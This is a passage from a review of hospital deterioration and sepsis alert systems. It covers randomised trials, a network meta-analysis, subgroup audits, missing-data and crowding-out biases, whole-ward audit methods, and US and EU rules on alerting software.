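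Randomising individual patients may have hidden some benefit if the alerts also made doctors more vigilant about the comparison group. Sepsis Watch made one physician at Duke more vigilant in this way. Doctors may also have already recognised sepsis in most of these patients, as they had in many of the cases that Epic's first model flagged at Michigan.

### A display that drew the sickest patients

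Keim-Malpass and colleagues randomised beds, rather than patients or wards, in their trial of a display of changing risk on a Virginia heart ward. The display did not reduce deterioration. Veeva's *Predictive Monitoring Impact in Acute Care Cardiology Trial* describes the plan to give clusters of three to five beds either the display or standard monitoring alone for two months at a time. The care team was also to hear the scores of patients in the display beds at daily rounds, so that staff did not have to rely entirely on looking at a screen.

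Randomising beds keeps staff, season and ward policy the same for both groups, but sicker patients moved into beds with the display, which makes the display look worse than it was. Yin and colleagues rate the trial at high risk of bias for this reason. The analysis stopped following patients when they moved, which avoids attributing one group's outcomes to the other but loses information about the patients who worried staff.

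The moves suggest that clinicians saw some value in the display. They are also a reason for caution about trials in which staff can choose who gets the technology after randomisation. To forbid such moves, a hospital would have to override the judgement of the staff looking after the patients.

Neither CONCERN nor this display required staff to respond, and the two trials had very different results. CONCERN summarised what nurses were doing, while the display in Virginia used physiological data from monitors. The display may have had less to add because staff on that ward were already watching heart rhythms continuously. The problems with each trial could also explain much of the difference.

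### Higher mortality after kidney-injury alerts

Wilson and colleagues (2021) reported a more troubling result in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, a randomised trial of 6,030 patients with acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, at six hospitals in Yale's health system. For half of the patients, a pop-up alerted the clinician to the injury and offered a set of relevant orders. The alert used a rule based on blood creatinine, so it detected injuries that had already begun instead of predicting them.

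Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients in the alert group had died, needed dialysis or developed worse kidney injury, compared with 20.9% of the comparison group, so the alert did not improve this combined outcome overall. But at the two non-teaching hospitals, which had 765 of the patients, 15.6% of the alert group died, compared with 8.6% of the comparison group. If the groups were about equal in size, that is roughly 60 deaths against 33.

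Chance is one possible explanation. Researchers who split a trial by hospital, age, sex and severity often find a subgroup that seems to do badly. But a difference this large would arise by chance only about three times in a thousand in a single comparison, so it deserves more weight than most subgroup results.

A second possibility is that the alert led doctors to do something harmful, such as giving fluid to a patient who couldn't get rid of it or stopping a drug the patient needed. Clinicians changed some of their kidney care after alerts, but Wilson and colleagues found that the changes they measured did not appear to explain the deaths. The study could have missed a harmful response that the records captured poorly.

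The difference between types of hospital might also be due to who read the pop-up. At a teaching hospital, several doctors of different seniority usually discuss a patient, and one of them may notice that a standard response is wrong for that person. A doctor working alone is less likely to have such a mistake caught. No trial has tested this explanation, and the same alert might do no harm in other non-teaching hospitals. But the result does undermine the common assumption that unnecessary alerts do nothing worse than waste a little time.

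### Who should get the alert

Two trials at Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St. Louis sent alerts about deteriorating patients to different staff. In the first, *A trial of a real-time Alert for clinical deterioration* (Bailey, Chen and colleagues, 2013), a model alerted nurses on eight general wards. This did not demonstrably improve outcomes, according to the report of the second trial, *A randomized trial of real‐time automated clinical deterioration alerts* (Kollef, Chen and colleagues, 2014). Kollef and colleagues therefore sent the alerts to the rapid response team, on eight medical units without continuous monitoring. Their trial lasted four months, which is short for a study of deaths.

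The non-randomised programmes suggested that a strong response might matter more than a sophisticated model, but trials of response systems support this only weakly. Yin and colleagues pooled three trials that combined simple calling criteria with an emergency or outreach team. The odds ratio for confirmed cardiac arrest or resuscitation was 0.94 (95% confidence interval 0.77 to 1.14), which is compatible with either a reduction of about a fifth or a small increase.

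One of two trials that Yin and colleagues pooled alerted a pharmacist as well as the doctor to possible sepsis in the emergency department. Across both trials, the time to antibiotics was 11% shorter with an alert, but the uncertainty interval ran from 49% shorter to 56% longer. With only two trials and very uneven waiting times, the pooled result tells us little about either approach.

The SEPTIC trial tests who should receive sepsis alerts by comparing alerts to nurses, to prescribers, to both and to neither. Researchers can use these four groups to estimate the effect of each kind of alert and whether adding the second to the first makes a difference. Alerting both clinicians might get a patient treated sooner, or each might assume that the other is responding. Yin and colleagues searched for newly published trials until July 2026, and SEPTIC is not among the 28 they include.

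### Pooling the trials

Yin and colleagues combined the trials in a network meta-analysis, which compares several treatments at once, including pairs no trial has compared directly. They sorted surveillance outside intensive care into three kinds. Rule-based systems apply fixed criteria such as qSOFA, predictive models estimate risk from past data, and continuous monitoring tracks vital signs without gaps. An odds ratio below 1 in the table means fewer events than with standard care. Brackets show 95% credible intervals, which contain the true value with 95% probability if the statistical model is right.

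| | Trials behind the estimate for deaths | Deaths | Unplanned transfers to intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based alerts | 1 | 0.91 (0.35–2.30) | 1.20 (0.56–2.59) |
| Predictive models | 2 | 1.22 (0.61–2.31) | 0.95 (0.58–1.52) |
| Continuous monitoring | 3 | 0.70 (0.36–1.29) | 0.70 (0.37–1.28) |

The odds ratio of 1.22 for predictive models is too imprecise to show that they raise the odds of death, because its interval includes both a 39% reduction and more than a doubling. Kaiser Permanente's relative risk of 0.84 would fall well within that interval. Yin and colleagues rate their confidence in every comparison as very low and warn against reading the results as evidence that any kind of surveillance is ineffective.

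Only two trials contribute to that figure, one by Kollef and colleagues and one by Keim-Malpass and colleagues. The second had 10,422 visits, so it probably supplies about three-quarters of the 13,716 observations in the whole mortality analysis. The moves between beds in that trial could raise the odds ratio above 1 even if the display did no harm.

The three large trials that reported fewer deaths are all missing from the main analysis.

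| Trial | Patients or stays | Why its deaths are not in the main analysis |
|---|---|---|
| CONCERN | 60,893 | It mixed ordinary wards with intensive care and gave no separate result for the wards |
| SCREEN | 60,055 | It counted hospital deaths up to 90 days |
| AI electrocardiogram | 15,965 | It reported deaths over 90 days, as a hazard ratio |

Together, the excluded trials have about ten times as many patients as the trials that remain. Yin and colleagues counted only deaths in hospital or within 30 days, and they didn't treat hazard ratios as interchangeable with odds ratios. These rules are defensible, because without them the pooled figure would mix different quantities. The most debatable exclusion is SCREEN. Half of its patients left hospital within four days, so most of its deaths in hospital would probably have come within 30 days.

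When Yin and colleagues added SCREEN in a secondary analysis, the odds ratio for rule-based alerts moved from 0.91 to 0.86, and the interval narrowed to 0.53–1.41. That is still far wider than the interval from SCREEN alone, which had 60,000 patients. The analysis assumes that the true effect varies between alerts and hospitals, and it estimates the average. Two trials are too few to show how much the effect varies, so the average remains uncertain even when one trial is very large. A hospital considering SCREEN's exact alert and response would learn more from SCREEN's own result than from the pooled estimate.

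No trial has compared rule-based alerts, predictive models and continuous monitoring with one another, so Yin and colleagues could compare them only indirectly, through their results against standard care. Dividing 1.22 by 0.91 gives an odds ratio of 1.34 for predictive models against rule-based alerts, with an interval from 0.41 to 4.11. This comparison assumes that standard care was similar in each trial, but patients in Virginia had continuous monitoring and those in St. Louis did not.

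Yin and colleagues recommend trials that compare different kinds of surveillance while keeping the response the same. The next large trial will instead use a stepped-wedge design to test a model that predicts cardiac arrest. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the plan, which involves several South Korean hospitals. Some of the researchers work for VUNO, which supplies the software. As in SCREEN, the result will depend on how well the analysis separates the alert's effect from the effects of everything else that changes over time.

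## What is known about the patients who are not flagged

Most evaluations of alerts focus on the patients who trigger them. The planned South Korean trial will include everyone admitted to its wards, but its main comparison will mostly cover patients above the alert threshold. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this limits what they can conclude about hospital patients as a whole.

Each unflagged patient is at low risk, but there are so many of them that they account for much of the harm. Escobar's study at Kaiser Permanente included 504,889 hospital stays without an alert and 43,949 with one. In hospital, 1.1% of the unflagged patients died, compared with about 13% of the flagged ones. These figures imply that about half of all hospital deaths were in the unflagged group. Staff probably expected some of these deaths, and no alert would have prevented them.

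A patient who needs help can go unnoticed for at least four reasons. The model may underestimate the risk for patients like him, or staff may have recorded too little about him. Nurses may be busy with flagged patients, or they may take the absence of an alert as a sign that he is well.

### Groups whose risk the model underestimates

In a subgroup audit, analysts compare a model's accuracy across groups of patients. Wong and colleagues did this for Epic's second sepsis model by age, sex, race and ethnicity. Accuracy mostly varied with how common sepsis was in each group, and no group stood out from that pattern.

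This comparison is only partly reassuring because it used AUCs, and *KAISEN* (2026) warns that an acceptable AUC can hide poor calibration in a subgroup. If a model estimated everyone's risk in one group at half its true value, a patient with a true risk of 15% would score 7.5% and fall below Kaiser Permanente's 8% threshold.

Another problem is that Wong and colleagues' test at Michigan included only 32 Asian and 45 Hispanic patients with sepsis. If the model caught 60% of the 32 Asian patients, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 43% to 77%, so a serious shortfall could easily go undetected.

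*P-WIN deployment* describes a model that predicts critical deterioration in a children's intensive care unit. The model caught 83% of events in white children and 57% in Black children (P = 0.07). The paper concludes that the model was fair because none of the differences between groups was statistically significant. The gap of 26 percentage points could be due to chance in a sample this small, but the result doesn't settle whether the model is fair.

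Small samples also limit audits of groups defined by more than one trait. Researchers who tested a commercial deterioration index in the American Midwest wanted to examine groups such as young Black women, but many of these groups contained few patients or none (*Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults*). A model's sensitivity can vary across such groups. *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* reports that Epic's end-of-life model had lower sensitivity for Hispanic cancer inpatients than for others, and especially low sensitivity for Hispanic men. That model prompts conversations about future care rather than urgent visits.

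How well a model ranks patients by risk can also depend on their age. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* tested a model that predicts death among intensive care patients. Its AUC was 0.95 for those aged 18 to 49 but 0.85 for those aged 80 or over, who had the highest death rate. Ranking may be harder in a group where almost everyone is seriously ill. Even so, a hospital using such a model would get the least reliable ranking for its oldest patients.

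Wong and colleagues think Epic's model is worse at finding sepsis that develops in hospital than sepsis that starts before a patient arrives. They base this on a comparison of four health systems, so other differences between the sites could explain the pattern.

Wong and colleagues did not audit accuracy by language or by how often staff took measurements. Language could matter because staff may record less about a patient who can't easily describe her symptoms to them. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, a 2026 review, recommends reporting accuracy and calibration by language, insurance and other illnesses, as well as by age, sex and race. Only one of the studies it covers reported subgroups this way, and none set a minimum accuracy for each group in advance.

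### Predicting care instead of illness

An audit can miss a bias that is built into the outcome a model predicts. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial algorithm that health systems used to choose patients for extra care. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, they examined the records of 49,618 primary care patients, 6,079 of them Black and 43,539 white. The algorithm used past health spending as a substitute for illness. Spending on Black patients was lower than spending on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm selected too few Black patients. An analyst who compared its predictions only with spending could have missed this bias.

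Sepsis models have a related problem, because their labels depend on what doctors ordered. Wong and colleagues note that their test excluded cases of sepsis that nobody treated. Suppose two groups of 100 patients each include 10 with sepsis, and doctors recognise nine of the cases in one group but only six in the other. A model trained on those records would learn risks of 9% and 6%. With a threshold of 8%, it would flag only the group in which doctors already recognised more of the cases. The model would still appear perfectly calibrated when checked against the same records.

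The bias may be smaller for sepsis than for spending, because patients who become severely ill usually get antibiotics eventually. But an audit that uses the same records as the model can't measure the bias.

### Patients with few measurements

*Diagnostic suspicion bias and machine learning* (Prasad, Aydemir and colleagues, 2023) describes how a sparse record could delay a diagnosis. A doctor doesn't suspect sepsis and so orders no tests. Because the model has no abnormal results, it rates the patient's risk as low. This reassures the doctor, who waits even longer to order tests. Prasad and colleagues call this an "awareness deadlock". They cite a review of 107 prediction models, none of which accounted for clinicians choosing whom to test.

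In one study's training records, 51% of emergency patients without sepsis had no lactate test, compared with 1% of those with sepsis. Part of this difference is probably circular, because a patient without tests is less likely to meet the criteria for sepsis. Still, a model can learn to give untested patients a low risk, because doing so can improve its accuracy on past records.

One published sepsis model, with an AUC of 0.93 to 0.97, replaced every missing result with −9,999. The software might treat this as an impossibly low lactate level or as a sign that nobody had ordered the test. Either way, the score depends partly on what the doctor already suspects, because that influences which tests the doctor orders.

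Prasad and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by leaving out test results. One of their models used only age, sex and observations that nurses make for nearly every emergency patient on arrival. Its AUC was 0.77 in patients held back from training. Adding three yes-or-no questions and whether the patient had a major long-term illness raised the AUC to 0.83. Chart reviewers answered the questions, so the model may do worse with answers from nurses in a crowded department. Prasad and colleagues suggest the simpler model might work best as a prompt to order a lactate test or repeat the vital signs.

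Which patients are measured less often depends on the type of measurement. *Implicit bias in ICU electronic health record data* found, after adjusting for severity of illness, that patients aged 65 or over had their temperature taken an average of 12.2 times in their first day of intensive care, compared with 9.7 times for those aged 18 to 30. But older patients had fewer laboratory tests. *Moving beyond the empty cell* cites an analysis in which intensive care staff measured blood sugar 6% more often in Black patients and 11% more often in Hispanic patients than in white patients.

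The pattern was reversed for blood gas tests, which measure oxygen in arterial blood. *Analysis of Discrepancies Between Pulse Oximetry and Arterial Oxygen Saturation Measurements* found that white patients had at least one test in 5.6% of hospital encounters, compared with 2.8% for Black patients and 1.9% for Hispanic patients, although the groups had similar organ-failure scores. A model that treats a missing blood gas result as normal could therefore underestimate risk more often for Black and Hispanic patients. These studies measured how often staff took measurements, but not how much the differences changed patients' risk scores.

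Sometimes a patient's record contains almost nothing a model could use. *An observational study of monitoring of vital signs in children* covered 13 Kenyan hospitals. Among children who died on the day they were admitted or the day after, 15% to 25% had no recorded pulse or breathing rate. Some may have died before anyone could take these measurements.

*Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence* (2022) tests whether a method of filling in missing values leaves one group of patients worse off, using a model that predicts short-term survival in intensive care. It assumes that the hospital can give priority care to 30% of patients, then compares the share of high-risk patients in each group who would miss out. This is closer to a ward's problem than comparing AUCs, because it counts the patients staff would not reach.

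### Scores based on nurses' charting

CONCERN and similar models use how often staff chart observations as a sign of risk. Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features*, tested this on 63,285 intensive care admissions. Staff recorded heart rate an average of 37.5 times for patients who later died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 24.7 times for other patients. A model that used only charting frequency had an AUC of 0.67, the same as the MEWS score. A model that combined charting frequency with MEWS reached 0.71.

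Charting frequency is informative on average, but it could mislead staff about patients whom nurses visit less. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one shares a nurse with three others and the other shares a nurse with seven. If the busier nurse charts half as often, a score based on charting frequency will be lower for her patient, because a count of measurements can't distinguish staffing from severity of illness. Ghosh, Eshelman and colleagues (2017) name both as reasons why nurses depart from the schedule for vital signs (*Description of vital signs data measurement frequency in a medical/surgical unit*).

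Adding vital signs to the model may not correct the error. Wan and colleagues gave missing measurements zero MEWS points because nurses often do the same when they calculate the score by hand. A patient with few measurements could then get a low score both because staff charted infrequently and because the patient's vital signs appeared normal.

Amusa and colleagues warn that using vital-sign checks as inputs may also create feedback loops. For example, a patient with a green icon could get fewer checks and so keep a low score. Developers could compare each patient's charting with the norm for that ward and shift, which would correct for general understaffing but wouldn't help a patient whom one nurse had overlooked. The CONCERN trial reported average results across all patients, so even a confirmed fall in deaths wouldn't show how well the score works for the patients nurses visit least.

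### When flagged patients take up staff time

Hospital records suggest that one patient's crisis can affect the others on a ward. UChicago Medicine's *The neighborhood effect* describes a study of nearly 84,000 adults treated between 2009 and 2013. In the six hours after a patient died, had a cardiac arrest or went to intensive care, the odds of a similar event for another patient on the same ward were about 18% higher, and after two such events they were about 53% higher. Other patients also stayed in hospital longer.

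The researchers suggest that the first crisis may have drawn doctors and nurses away from other patients. Staff might also have become more alert after the crisis and transferred other patients sooner. Transfers would then rise without anyone being worse off. A visit prompted by an alert usually takes much less time than a crisis, so its effect on other patients is probably smaller.

Mann (2023), in *Negative Spillover*, explains how crowding out can distort a trial. All four of the conditions in the table must hold.

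| Condition | How a sepsis alert could meet it |
|---|---|
| Both groups share a resource | The same nurses look after patients with and without alerts |
| The resource is scarce | The nurses have no spare time |
| The intervention changes how staff use it | Alerts prompt extra visits |
| Its availability affects the results | Late visits delay treatment |

Mann thinks a small trial in intensive care may have met all four. The trial randomly assigned patients to the usual sepsis detection system, either alone or with an added machine-learning alert. Deaths in hospital were more than 50% lower with the added alert. The alert may have helped these patients, but it may also have drawn staff away from the comparison group.

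An extreme example shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose each group has 100 patients, and 20 in each would die without the new alert. The alert then draws clinicians' attention to one group and away from the other, so that seven fewer patients die in the first and seven more die in the second. With 13 deaths in one group and 27 in the other, deaths appear to be 52% lower with the alert, although 40 patients die either way. Mann doesn't say that this happened, and the published results aren't enough to tell whether it did.

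Hiding group assignments from staff wouldn't prevent this distortion if the alert still changed how they spent their time. Mann also argues that the distortion is a patient safety issue, because people assigned to "usual care" may get less care than usual.

The Stanford comparison of patients on either side of the threshold could have the same problem. Gallo and colleagues drew all the patients from the same four units, so the two groups probably shared nurses and doctors, but the comparison doesn't show how busy those staff were.

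The effect on other patients can also be positive. Mann points out that timely treatment may make patients less ill overall and free staff to care for others, including those in the comparison group. The trial would then underestimate the benefit. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, about one alert in seven was for a patient who would deteriorate. If each visit takes 20 minutes and half of the needed visits prevent a crisis, staff spend nearly five hours on visits for each crisis they prevent. Other patients gain staff time only if the crisis would have taken more than that.

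Mann suggests looking for crowding out in a completed trial by comparing the comparison group's outcomes with those of similar patients before the trial. In a trial of inducing labour, the researchers had expected problems around birth in 3.5% of cases in the group without routine induction, but the rate was 5.4%. Longer stays by the induced women may have reduced the care available to the others, or the expected rate may have been wrong.

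A two-level randomised trial would give firmer evidence. Researchers could randomly assign hospitals to use alerts for none or half of their patients, then randomly choose which patients get alerts in the second group. If patients without alerts did worse in hospitals that used alerts than in hospitals that didn't, crowding out would be the likely cause.

Other designs try to prevent crowding out. Randomising whole hospitals or wards prevents it only if each has its own staff, and wards that share a rapid response team are not fully separate in this way. Mann also proposes a demand-balanced trial, in which the new alarm system produces the same average number of alarms per patient as the old one. Any difference in outcomes should then come from which patients the systems select, not from extra visits to one group.

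A demand-balanced trial can't show whether the hospital would do better with more or fewer alerts. One group may also take up more staff time even if both have the same number of alerts, because staff spend longer with patients who turn out to be ill. In a resource-balanced trial, researchers divide a resource such as appointments between the groups in proportion to the number of patients in each. On a ward, this could mean giving each group its own response nurses.

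### Why results for flagged patients can mislead

The invented figures below show how a programme can appear to save lives while total deaths rise slightly. They are averages over many groups of 1,000 patients, so they need not be whole numbers.

| | Patients | Deaths before alert | Deaths after alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 20 | 16 |
| Unflagged | 900 | 9 | 13.5 |
| Total | 1,000 | 29 | 29.5 |

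Deaths among flagged patients fall by a fifth, a larger drop than Kaiser Permanente reported. Among unflagged patients, the death rate rises from 1.0% to 1.5%, and the extra deaths outnumber those prevented. A study that followed only flagged patients would report a success. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise among unflagged patients, a study would need about 7,700 of them in each period.

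Kaiser Permanente's study was large enough to detect a rise in deaths among unflagged patients. Their adjusted relative risk of death was 0.97 with the programme (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.02). Their death rate within 30 days of admission was 4.2%, so even a 2% relative increase, the upper limit of that interval, would mean less than one extra death per 1,000 patients. Escobar estimates that the programme avoided three deaths per 1,000 patients on the wards. If that benefit was real, crowding out is unlikely to have cancelled it.

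Unflagged patients also went to intensive care slightly less often (relative risk 0.94, 0.89 to 0.99), but their rate of discharge was about 2% lower, which adds roughly an hour or two to an average stay of just over three days. Small delays in routine care could explain the longer stay, as could a gradual change in who was admitted that the adjustment missed. Because Kaiser Permanente added response nurses who had no other patients, its result is weak evidence about hospitals where ward nurses answer the alerts themselves.

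The public accounts of RWJBarnabas's alerts don't allow the same check. *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026) and Rutgers Health's account give death rates only for high-risk patients. Neither reports whether other patients waited longer or died more often.

In their British study of automatic notifications, Subbe and colleagues report total deaths and deaths among patients with a notification. Subtracting the second from the first gives the deaths among patients without one.

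| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a notification | 67 of 304 died (22.0%) | 63 of 365 died (17.3%) |
| Patients without one | 106 of 1,835 died (5.8%) | 84 of 1,898 died (4.4%) |

Deaths fell by four among patients with notifications and by 22 among the others, although the number of patients rose in both groups. There is no sign of crowding out. But a notification can't directly help a patient who never has one, so most of the overall fall in deaths must have another explanation. The response team may have freed ward staff for other patients, care may have been improving generally, or the fall among patients without notifications may be due to chance. A study of flagged patients alone would not have revealed this reason to doubt that the notifications caused the improvement.

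### When staff take silence as reassurance

Most of the direct evidence about what people do when a system gives no alert comes from laboratory experiments, such as the one in which medical students missed more prescribing errors with a faulty alert system than with no system. The ward studies of monitor alarms and sepsis alerts, described earlier, timed or counted responses to alerts, so they don't show how quickly staff help a patient the system has missed.

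Without an alert, a worried nurse might also find it harder to persuade a doctor to come, since a busy doctor could take the lack of an alert as a reason to wait. Wan and colleagues cite earlier research in which nurses had difficulty justifying their concern when a patient's vital signs hadn't changed or a prediction model hadn't reached its threshold. The research identifies this difficulty as an obstacle but doesn't show how often it delays treatment.

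A hospital could measure how alerts affect unflagged patients by first running the model silently and recording which deteriorating patients it fails to flag. After launch, it could check whether such patients wait longer for treatment. Longer waits on busy shifts could occur because staff are occupied with flagged patients, but longer waits on quiet shifts would suggest that staff were relying on the lack of an alert.

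### An audit of the whole ward

To look for all these problems, a hospital would need to follow every patient on a ward before and after it introduces an alert. It should calculate scores for both periods with the same version of the model and the same threshold, so that it compares similar patients. It should put patients without a score in their own group. It should also report results for the whole ward, because changes in charting after the launch could move patients between the flagged and unflagged groups.

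| What to measure for every patient | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, cardiac arrests and unplanned transfers to intensive care | Whether gains for flagged patients come with losses for others |
| Visits by nurses, doctors and the response team, and overdue vital signs | Whether unflagged patients get less attention |
| Time from the first sign of deterioration to treatment, and waits for routine care such as pain relief | Whether treatment comes later |

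Time to treatment can be misleading on its own. Suppose a patient's blood pressure falls at 2 a.m. Before the alert system is introduced, a nurse finds this at 3 a.m. and a doctor treats it at 4. After it is introduced, the nurse is busy with flagged patients, so she finds it at 5 a.m. and the doctor treats it at 6. The chart shows a one-hour delay in both cases because it counts from when the nurse found the problem, although treatment came two hours later in the second. An audit should therefore also record how long each patient had gone without a check.

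Visits are hard to count from charts because staff don't always write a note when they check on a patient. Observers could count visits during a sample of shifts before and after the alert is introduced. Comparing the ward with a similar one that doesn't have the alert would help separate the alert's effects from those of winter illness or staff shortages, provided the two wards don't share a response team.

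Which patients were missed could also point to a cause. If many of them belong to one group and have complete records, the model may be underestimating that group's risk. If they have few measurements, sparse charting is a more likely cause. The review of emergency medicine also recommends tracking how often staff accept or override alerts for each group of patients, which could show whether staff take alerts about some groups less seriously.

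An illness that nobody documented won't appear in the records. Nurses could look for such cases by assessing a random sample of unflagged patients. In the earlier example, 4 of the 886 unflagged patients deteriorated, so nurses would have to assess about 220 to find one. Reviewing the charts of unflagged patients who died or went unexpectedly to intensive care would take much less nursing time, but it would miss patients who recovered on the ward after a late diagnosis.

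## What regulators and accrediting bodies require of alerting models

The main US and EU rules on alerting software mostly cover whether a product counts as a medical device, what its maker must test and disclose, and how staff supervise it. None of them requires a hospital to audit a whole ward, including patients the software didn't flag.

### When an alert is a medical device

In the United States, a 2016 law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration interprets that law in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). To qualify, software must meet four conditions:

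- It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from devices such as heart monitors.
- It displays or analyses medical information about a patient.
- It supports a health professional's decision or offers recommendations.
- It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that she need not rely mainly on the software.

Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, software for time-critical decisions failed the third condition, so most sepsis alerts counted as devices. The agency removed most of that language in January 2026, though National Law Review reports that one mention remains, perhaps by oversight. The FDA now considers time pressure and the level of automation under the fourth condition. Mondaq's *A Relaxing 2026* explains that this is because professionals are more prone to automation bias when they don't have time to consider other information.

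Lawyers disagree about how much this changes. JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* argues that the FDA has walked back both factors and widened the exemption. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) finds no fundamental shift, which seems more accurate for ward alerts because the FDA moved the two factors rather than removing them. On Faegre Drinker's (2026) reading, the FDA still oversees near-continuous measurements and near-term predictions, but vital signs taken at a single visit don't count as a "pattern". According to Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, the FDA still lists software that predicts 24-hour cardiovascular risk as an example of a device.

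The harder cases are scores that use vital signs charted every few hours and come with explanations. If a company sold an alert like Duke's page, which gives a nurse a 12-hour warning and no explanation, it would probably fail the fourth condition. An alert that listed contributing factors, as CONCERN does, would have a better chance. The FDA is in effect treating explanations as protection against automation bias, although in Jabbour's experiment explanations gave clinicians little protection from a biased model. The fourth condition concerns recommendations, so it does not protect patients whom the software does not flag.

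### What the authorised products had to show

Sepsis ImmunoScore, made by Prenosis, was the first sepsis-prediction software in its class that the FDA authorised. It uses up to 22 measurements, including blood markers of sepsis, to place a patient in one of four risk groups. It makes a single prediction, and only after a doctor has suspected sepsis and ordered a blood culture, so it helps with patients who already have a doctor's attention.

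On 30 April 2026 the FDA cleared Bayesian Health's Sepsis Flagging Device, the commercial form of TREWS, which looks for sepsis in patients not already suspected of having it. The device monitors adults throughout a hospital stay using 115 inputs from the record. The summary that FDA (2026) published with the clearance letter describes a test on 7,732 encounters at four hospitals. Software first screened out the clearly negative cases, and physicians then judged which of the remaining patients had sepsis.

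| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 185 | 784 | 969 |
| Not flagged | 48 | 6,715 | 6,763 |
| Total | 233 | 7,499 | 7,732 |

The device flagged 79.4% of the septic encounters (95% confidence interval 74.2% to 84.6%). Bayesian Health missed the stricter target it had set in advance, a lower confidence limit above 80%. The FDA cleared the device anyway, based on "the totality of device performance", which included the accuracy of individual flags. Of 1,895 flags, 221 were correct (a positive predictive value of 11.7%), so there were between seven and eight false flags for each correct one. The positive predictive value is about 19% when counted by encounter.

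A flag counted as correct if it came within 24 hours before or after the onset of sepsis, so the 79.4% doesn't measure early warning. The inputs also include medications and consult orders, so some of the 185 detections may have followed a doctor's own suspicion, as most of the first Epic model's did at Michigan. The summary gives no result for flags that came before treatment.

The summary also reports no significant differences by race, sex, age or ethnicity, but with only 233 septic encounters split among these groups, the test could have missed a large difference.

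The company also didn't have to show that patients did better. It used the 510(k) route, which requires a product to be substantially equivalent to one already on the market, in this case ImmunoScore. News reports of the clearance, such as CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*, cite an 18% lower death rate when clinicians acted on TREWS alerts. That figure comes from the comparison of quick and slow responses at Johns Hopkins, in which every patient had an alert. The FDA's summary doesn't include it in the clinical evidence.

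A hospital can't assume it will get the same positive predictive value as in the test. If sensitivity and the false alert rate stayed the same, the value per encounter would be about 7% where 1% of patients have sepsis and about 33% where 6% do. Under the device's plan, the company will monitor the flags' accuracy after launch and report it to users. This is the strongest such commitment in any of the US rules. It is unclear from the summary whether users will see results for their own hospital.

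The FDA has also cleared software that predicts patient deterioration in general, including CLEWICU for intensive care in 2021 and eCART for hospital wards in 2024. But many hospitals use models with no clearance. When the FDA cleared Bayesian's device, Healthcare Dive reported that the other authorised sepsis tools all required a physician to suspect sepsis first. Epic's sepsis model, which hundreds of hospitals use, requires no such suspicion, so it can't have been one of them. More vendors may seek clearance for financial reasons. Medical Device Network reported that Bayesian hoped clearance would qualify its customers for an additional Medicare payment.

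### Transparency rules that end on 28 December

Another federal office, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), certifies health-record software. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. Since January 2025, a developer whose certified product includes a predictive tool has had to give users 31 facts about the tool, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). These include who built and paid for it, which patients it is for, what data it was trained on, how well it performs and how the developer will monitor it. Developers must also manage the tool's risks.

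These duties are still in force in early December 2026, but a new ONC rule, HTI-5, abolishes them and takes effect on 28 December (GAO, *Department of Health and Human Services*). ONC had proposed removing 34 of its 60 certification criteria and removed 14, but it still dropped the AI requirements. Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that the change also ends federal checks on whether developers watch for declining accuracy.

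The outgoing rule required developers to disclose how they had validated a tool, but not to validate it again at each site, so it did not test whether an alert worked at a particular hospital. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains that the rule covered only tools supplied as part of certified software. It therefore did not cover a model that a hospital built for itself, like Duke's. Even so, a hospital choosing between products could ask for the 31 facts and know that the vendor had to have them.

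A separate federal rule against discrimination still requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify decision-support tools that use traits such as race, sex or age as inputs, and to reduce any resulting discrimination. A model that uses none of those traits can still underestimate one group's risk, for example because staff order fewer tests for patients in that group.

### Guidance from the Joint Commission

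The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, could make monitoring AI tools a condition of accreditation, but so far it has only recommended it. In September 2025, it and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, published guidance on the responsible use of AI. They recommend that hospitals set up oversight of their AI tools, ask vendors how they tested the tools, monitor performance after launch (more closely for riskier tools), and report safety problems confidentially.

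This is the only US document of the three that assigns continuing measurement to the hospital, where most of the failures occur. But it is voluntary, and it covers every kind of AI, from scheduling to image analysis. A hospital could follow it by checking a sepsis model's AUC once a year, which could miss a surge in alerts like the one at the start of the pandemic.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes its main duties on "high-risk" systems, and an alert can become one in two ways. The first is through the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" and software that ranks emergency calls. This plainly covers a tool that ranks patients in an emergency department, but it is less clear whether it covers a deterioration alert on an ordinary ward.

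The second way software can be high-risk is by needing an outside body's approval as a medical device. This will cover most ward alerts, because EU device law generally requires that approval for software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment. Software falls into a stricter class if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death.

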